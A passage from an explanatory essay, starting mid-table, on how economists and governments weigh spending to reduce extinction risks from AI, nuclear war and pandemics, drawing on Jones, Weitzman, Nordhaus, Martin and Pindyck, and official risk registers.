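| 20 billion (shrinking population) | 34.8 million | 88 million | 2.5 times |
| 65 billion (20% risk every century) | 39.3 million | 223 million | 5.7 times |
| 100 trillion | 10.03 billion | 300.03 billion | 30 times |

B is worse in every row that counts future people. The size of the future matters much more in deciding how much a society should give up to prevent extinction and whether tiny reductions in the risk are worth anything.

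The usual reply to Thorstad is that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be safer, an idea known as the time of perils. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each one after that, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so removing the present risk adds about 2,000 centuries to its expected future. AI could fit this pattern because people would get only one chance to learn to control systems more capable than themselves. If they succeed, those systems may help guard against other dangers. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. It would have to stay very low for thousands of centuries, through every later invention, and the only grounds for expecting this are hopes that AI or settlements on other planets will make people safe.

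Some actions, such as a lasting treaty or a reliable method of alignment, might also halve the risk permanently. If the risk fell from 20% to 10% in every century, humanity would gain about five more centuries in expectation, 10 times as much as from halving it in this century alone. However, few institutions have lasted 500 years, so a claim of permanence needs better evidence than a claim about the next decade.

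We know how many people are alive now, but nobody can forecast the birth rate in 2500 or whether people will live on other planets by then. An estimate of 20 billion future lives is therefore no more secure than one of 100 trillion.

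## Economic models and government assessments: what gets priority

Governments rarely count future lives. When an agency decides whether a guard rail or a water filter is worth buying, it counts people alive now and puts a price on small changes in their chance of dying. Several economists have applied the same method to extinction.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules.

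The figure works only for small risks. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) points out that it doesn't tell us what a person would pay to avoid certain death, which might be far more. It also gives absurd totals for a whole country. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, or nearly 120 years of the country's GDP. Martin and Pindyck still think the figure suits pandemics, because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. The figure is harder to justify for a risk as large as Evan Hubinger's 10%.

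### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used this value in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) to estimate how much a country should spend on making AI safer. He starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone is a larger risk. At $10 million a life, removing it would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000).

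People can't buy complete safety, so Jones's main formula also includes what the spending achieves:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

For a rough answer, he assumes that spending 1% more would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size, which makes effectiveness 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180 years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 1.8%.

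In the baseline of Jones's full model, the danger arrives once, in ten years. No amount of spending can remove half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The table shows Jones's results for the best amount to spend in each year before the danger arrives, when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
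|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

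These shares look much too high on the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000. It would lower each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption.

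If both are in ten-year units, the value of life in the formula is a tenth as large. The best amount to spend in the baseline is then zero for a 1% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. So the full model still supports enormous spending for someone who agrees with Hubinger, but none for someone who puts the risk at 1% and accepts Jones's other assumptions.

The same correction cuts the rough answer from 1.8% to 0.18%, which is still about $50 billion a year for the United States. The full model uses the same risk and the same value of life as the rough formula, but its answer is zero because the first dollars reduce the risk less. In the full model, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by only about one in 8 million. If it lowered the risk by a hundred times that, spending it would be an easy decision. The effectiveness of spending is therefore the assumption that matters most, and it has the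 least evidence behind it.

In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the scenarios he considered. He was more cautious with Gilson (2026), saying he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to escape the risk, even if it is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun thinks. But their figure assumes that the money would guarantee a good outcome, and no existing programme offers that guarantee.

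### The case without future generations

Jones's baseline counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley do the same in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. A programme that cut the chance of all Americans dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at the usual $10 million per life. Even a government that ignored future generations and people abroad should fund the programme if it cost less than that.

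Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations would justify too much. If trillions of lives are at stake, a government should impose extreme costs on its present citizens for a tiny reduction in the risk, which a democratic government can't do. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending to measures that are worth their price to the people who pay for them. Some citizens also care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend what citizens are willing to pay for that too.

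This argument is more useful to a finance minister because it doesn't require settling any of the disputes about the distant future. But it has the same weakness as Jones's model, because the $3.4 trillion depends entirely on the assumed 0.1 points.

Governments might spend too little on AI safety partly because the benefits are shared worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only them ignores 96% of the lives its programme would protect. Every other government has the same reason to wait for someone else to pay. AI companies have an even stronger reason to underspend, because they keep the profit from a risky model while everyone shares the danger. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

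### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The calculations so far have used a single probability and a single loss. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that for some dangers, such as climate change, no such calculation gives a definite answer. His 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at roughly 5%, and above 20°C at roughly 1%, if governments tightened their policies only gradually.

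A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people have too little experience of extreme events to rule out the worst ones. If each further loss also matters more to people as they get poorer, the expected harm may have no limit. This result, called the dismal theorem, implies that society should pay almost anything to reduce such a risk.

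In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus of Yale gave a simpler version that shows when the theorem holds. In his version, consumption falls by half, then by half again, and so on. Each halving makes the welfare loss several times larger and the outcome several times less likely. The table uses two of his sets of assumptions.

| | Loss grows with each halving | Probability shrinks with each halving | Contribution to expected loss |
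|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate aversion to risk, thinner tail | 2.8 times | 5.7 times | Halves each time, so the sum is finite |
| Stronger aversion to risk, fatter tail | 5.7 times | 4 times | Grows by 41% each time, so the sum has no limit |

A fat tail is therefore enough only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail didn't seem fat enough.

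He also objected to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact. People don't behave like that, and the philosophical problems with infinite losses give them good reason not to.

His most useful objection for thinking about AI is that the theorem doesn't include policies. Suppose the worst asteroids would cause an unlimited loss but nobody could stop them. The expected loss would be infinite, but that shouldn't affect what a government does, because spending wouldn't change the outcome. Likewise, a warning that AI might be unboundedly dangerous can't guide policy until somebody says what would reduce the danger.

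Weitzman made the sum finite by putting a very large but limited value on the end of civilisation, like the value of a statistical life on a larger scale. The answer then depends heavily on that value. Jones in effect chose a low one, because he added up individual deaths and gave the end of humanity no extra weight.

If a model assigns a fixed value to the loss from extinction, uncertainty about the probability is easier to handle. A minister who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act as if it were 5.05%, the average of the two. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher estimate, so being unsure which experts are right is a poor reason to ignore the worried ones.

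### Several catastrophes at once

A government could run Jones's calculation separately for AI, nuclear war and pandemics, then fund every programme that passes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why this can go wrong when the sums are large. Suppose two catastrophes would each halve consumption at some future date. If people faced only one, they would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. If they faced both, they would give up 40% to avert one, because the other would leave them poorer and less able to bear a further loss. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because paying for one programme leaves less to spend on the other.

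If each programme cost 35%, either would pass a cost-benefit test alone, because people would pay up to 40% for it. But they would do best to buy only one. After paying 40% for the first, they would give up at most a third of what remained to add the second, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

Martin and Pindyck's rule for choosing among any number of catastrophes is that benefits add but costs multiply. Let w be the largest share of consumption people would give up forever to avert a catastrophe, and c the share it would actually cost. At a common setting for aversion to risk, the steps are:

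benefit = w ÷ (1 − w)

cost = c ÷ (1 − c)

score = (1 + the sum of the benefits) ÷ (the product of 1 + cost for each catastrophe averted)

The best plan is to avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score. One of Martin and Pindyck's examples has three unnamed catastrophes. Suppose they are an AI catastrophe, nuclear war and a pandemic. Averting the AI catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. In the model's units, the AI catastrophe then has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and the other two each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

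| What society averts | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Nuclear war alone, or a pandemic alone | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 |
| AI catastrophe alone | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 = 1.37 |
| AI catastrophe and one of the others | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
| Nuclear war and a pandemic | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 = 1.41 |

A score of 1.41 means that the plan is as good as a permanent 41% rise in consumption. Each catastrophe is worth averting on its own, and AI is the best choice if society can avert only one, but the best plan leaves AI out. A government that dealt with the worst danger first and then looked at the others would miss the best plan.

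The result is also fragile, because a modest change in one uncertain cost would move AI from last choice to first. If averting the AI catastrophe cost a quarter of consumption instead of a third, averting it along with one of the other catastrophes would score 1.56, higher than any other plan.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to seven real dangers, which didn't include AI, using what they called rough numbers. They found that with moderate aversion to risk, society should avert a major epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With stronger aversion, society should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms.

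This model doesn't fit extinction well. In the example, other dangers make averting a catastrophe more valuable because they leave survivors poorer, but extinction leaves no survivors. If there is a 10% chance that a virus will soon kill everyone anyway, preventing extinction by AI saves fewer years of life on average, so it is worth less. Jones notes that such competing risks could reduce what people should pay to reduce the risk from AI, though only slightly if they are small.

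The interaction also matters much less at the scale of real budgets. If each of three programmes cost 0.1% of consumption and was worth 10%, society should buy all three, and the order would make no difference. Economics therefore doesn't require money for AI safety to come at the expense of preventing nuclear war, and people who say it must are describing how budgets work.

### The size of a risk and the next dollar

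Extra money isn't always best spent on the bigger risk. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing a billion people and a pandemic has a 0.5% chance of killing the same number. Suppose also that the best available AI programme costs $1 billion and lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.9995%, because nobody knows what works. For the same price, better monitoring of air and wastewater would lower the pandemic risk from 0.5% to 0.49%.

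| | AI | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths before spending | 50 million | 5 million |
| Expected deaths that $1 billion prevents | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per life saved | $200,000 | $10,000 |

The AI risk is ten times as large as the pandemic risk, but the first billion saves 20 times as many lives if it is spent on pandemics. That advantage would shrink as pandemic spending grew. If each further billion for pandemics saved half as many lives as the one before, the fifth would save 6,250 and the sixth only 3,125. The first billion for AI would save 5,000, so the sixth billion should go to AI.

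Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions including falling returns like these, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on information security, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents. The size of the risk sets a ceiling on spending, and the right amount below that ceiling depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the removable part of the risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, so the ceiling would be about 2% of GDP a year for ten years.

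This reasoning can favour AI as easily as pandemics. A field that few people have worked on may still have cheap discoveries to make, while nuclear diplomacy has had 80 years of attention. However, governments know how to stockpile masks and secure uranium, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence. Both arguments are guesses about what an extra dollar would achieve. Extinction forecasts can't show which is right, because they estimate only the size of the risk.

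### What official assessments compare

Official risk assessments mostly describe the size of risks too. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required a review of the worst dangers, and RAND wrote the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. RAND judged that the total risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of the first four, which people influence.

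An assessment that considers AI alongside nuclear war meets the request in the *Statement on AI Risk*, but Congress can't use it on its own to divide a budget. Congress would also need estimates of what each possible programme costs and how much it would reduce the risk.

National risk registers also distinguish poorly between the most extreme risks. The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register scores each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, based on a reasonable worst case. A pandemic got the highest score for impact and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. But the highest category for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone in the country. This scale is sensible for a document that helps hospitals and councils prepare for emergencies, but it makes the register nearly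 useless for comparing extinction risks.

The 2023 register did not score AI. It listed AI among the chronic risks, which build up over years, and mentioned misinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of the harm. An official who looked only at the scores would conclude that pandemics were a priority but could not tell whether AI was.

### Who spends what

Nobody seems to publish comparable totals for spending on AI safety, nuclear risk and biosecurity. The available figures cover different years and kinds of work, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

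| Danger | Public money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | About $2.6 billion, United States, fiscal 2024 | Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials |
| Biological | About $1 billion, United States, fiscal 2024 | BARDA, the agency that develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies |
| AI | £100 million, Britain, from 2023 | The initial budget of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |

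The American figures are yearly budgets for one programme or agency, while the British one was a starting fund. Growiec and Prettner say that spending on AI safety and alignment is close to 0% of world GDP and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget. That seems right about the scale, but the exact amount depends on what counts as safety spending. For example, work that stops a chatbot from ignoring instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Similarly, a missile-warning satellite may prevent an accidental war, but the budget lists it as a weapon system.

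Even so, these sums are far below the models' results. The corrected version of Jones's rough formula gives $50 billion a year for the United States alone. Even a tenth of that, $5 billion, would exceed the table's total.

### Whether AI has taken money from the other dangers

If concern about AI were diverting money from nuclear work, the effect would likely show up in private funding, because foundations can change their priorities faster than governments. But nuclear funding can also shrink for other reasons. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, decided to leave the field after a review concluded that its programme was unlikely to reach its main goal. It announced the decision in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

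Biosecurity has also suffered for other reasons. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, and Congress didn't provide it. The more recent cuts to American biodefence came from an administration whose president calls fear of AI a hoax, so concern about AI extinction probably didn't cause them.

There is better evidence that worry about AI has increased work on biosecurity. Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 told officials to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which they published in April 2024. Biosecurity experts had wanted such rules for years, and worry about AI led officials to write them, though Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is another example. For nuclear weapons, the clearest addition is an agreement, which cost almost nothing, between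 Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use them.

These cases can't rule out the possibility that work on AI took money and time from work on other risks. The British government's money for the lab might otherwise have gone to ordinary disease surveillance, and an official who spends a year on AI policy can't spend that year on arms control. A foundation that funds both AI safety and biosecurity from a fixed budget can give more to one only by giving less to the other. To measure the effect, researchers would have to track the same funders and officials from before 2023 and compare them with similar ones who took no interest in AI. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

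Funding prompted by worry about AI also tends to go to problems that AI contributes to. DNA screening does not stop a virus from jumping from a bat to a farmer, and worry about AI is not a new reason to pay for preventing that kind of pandemic.
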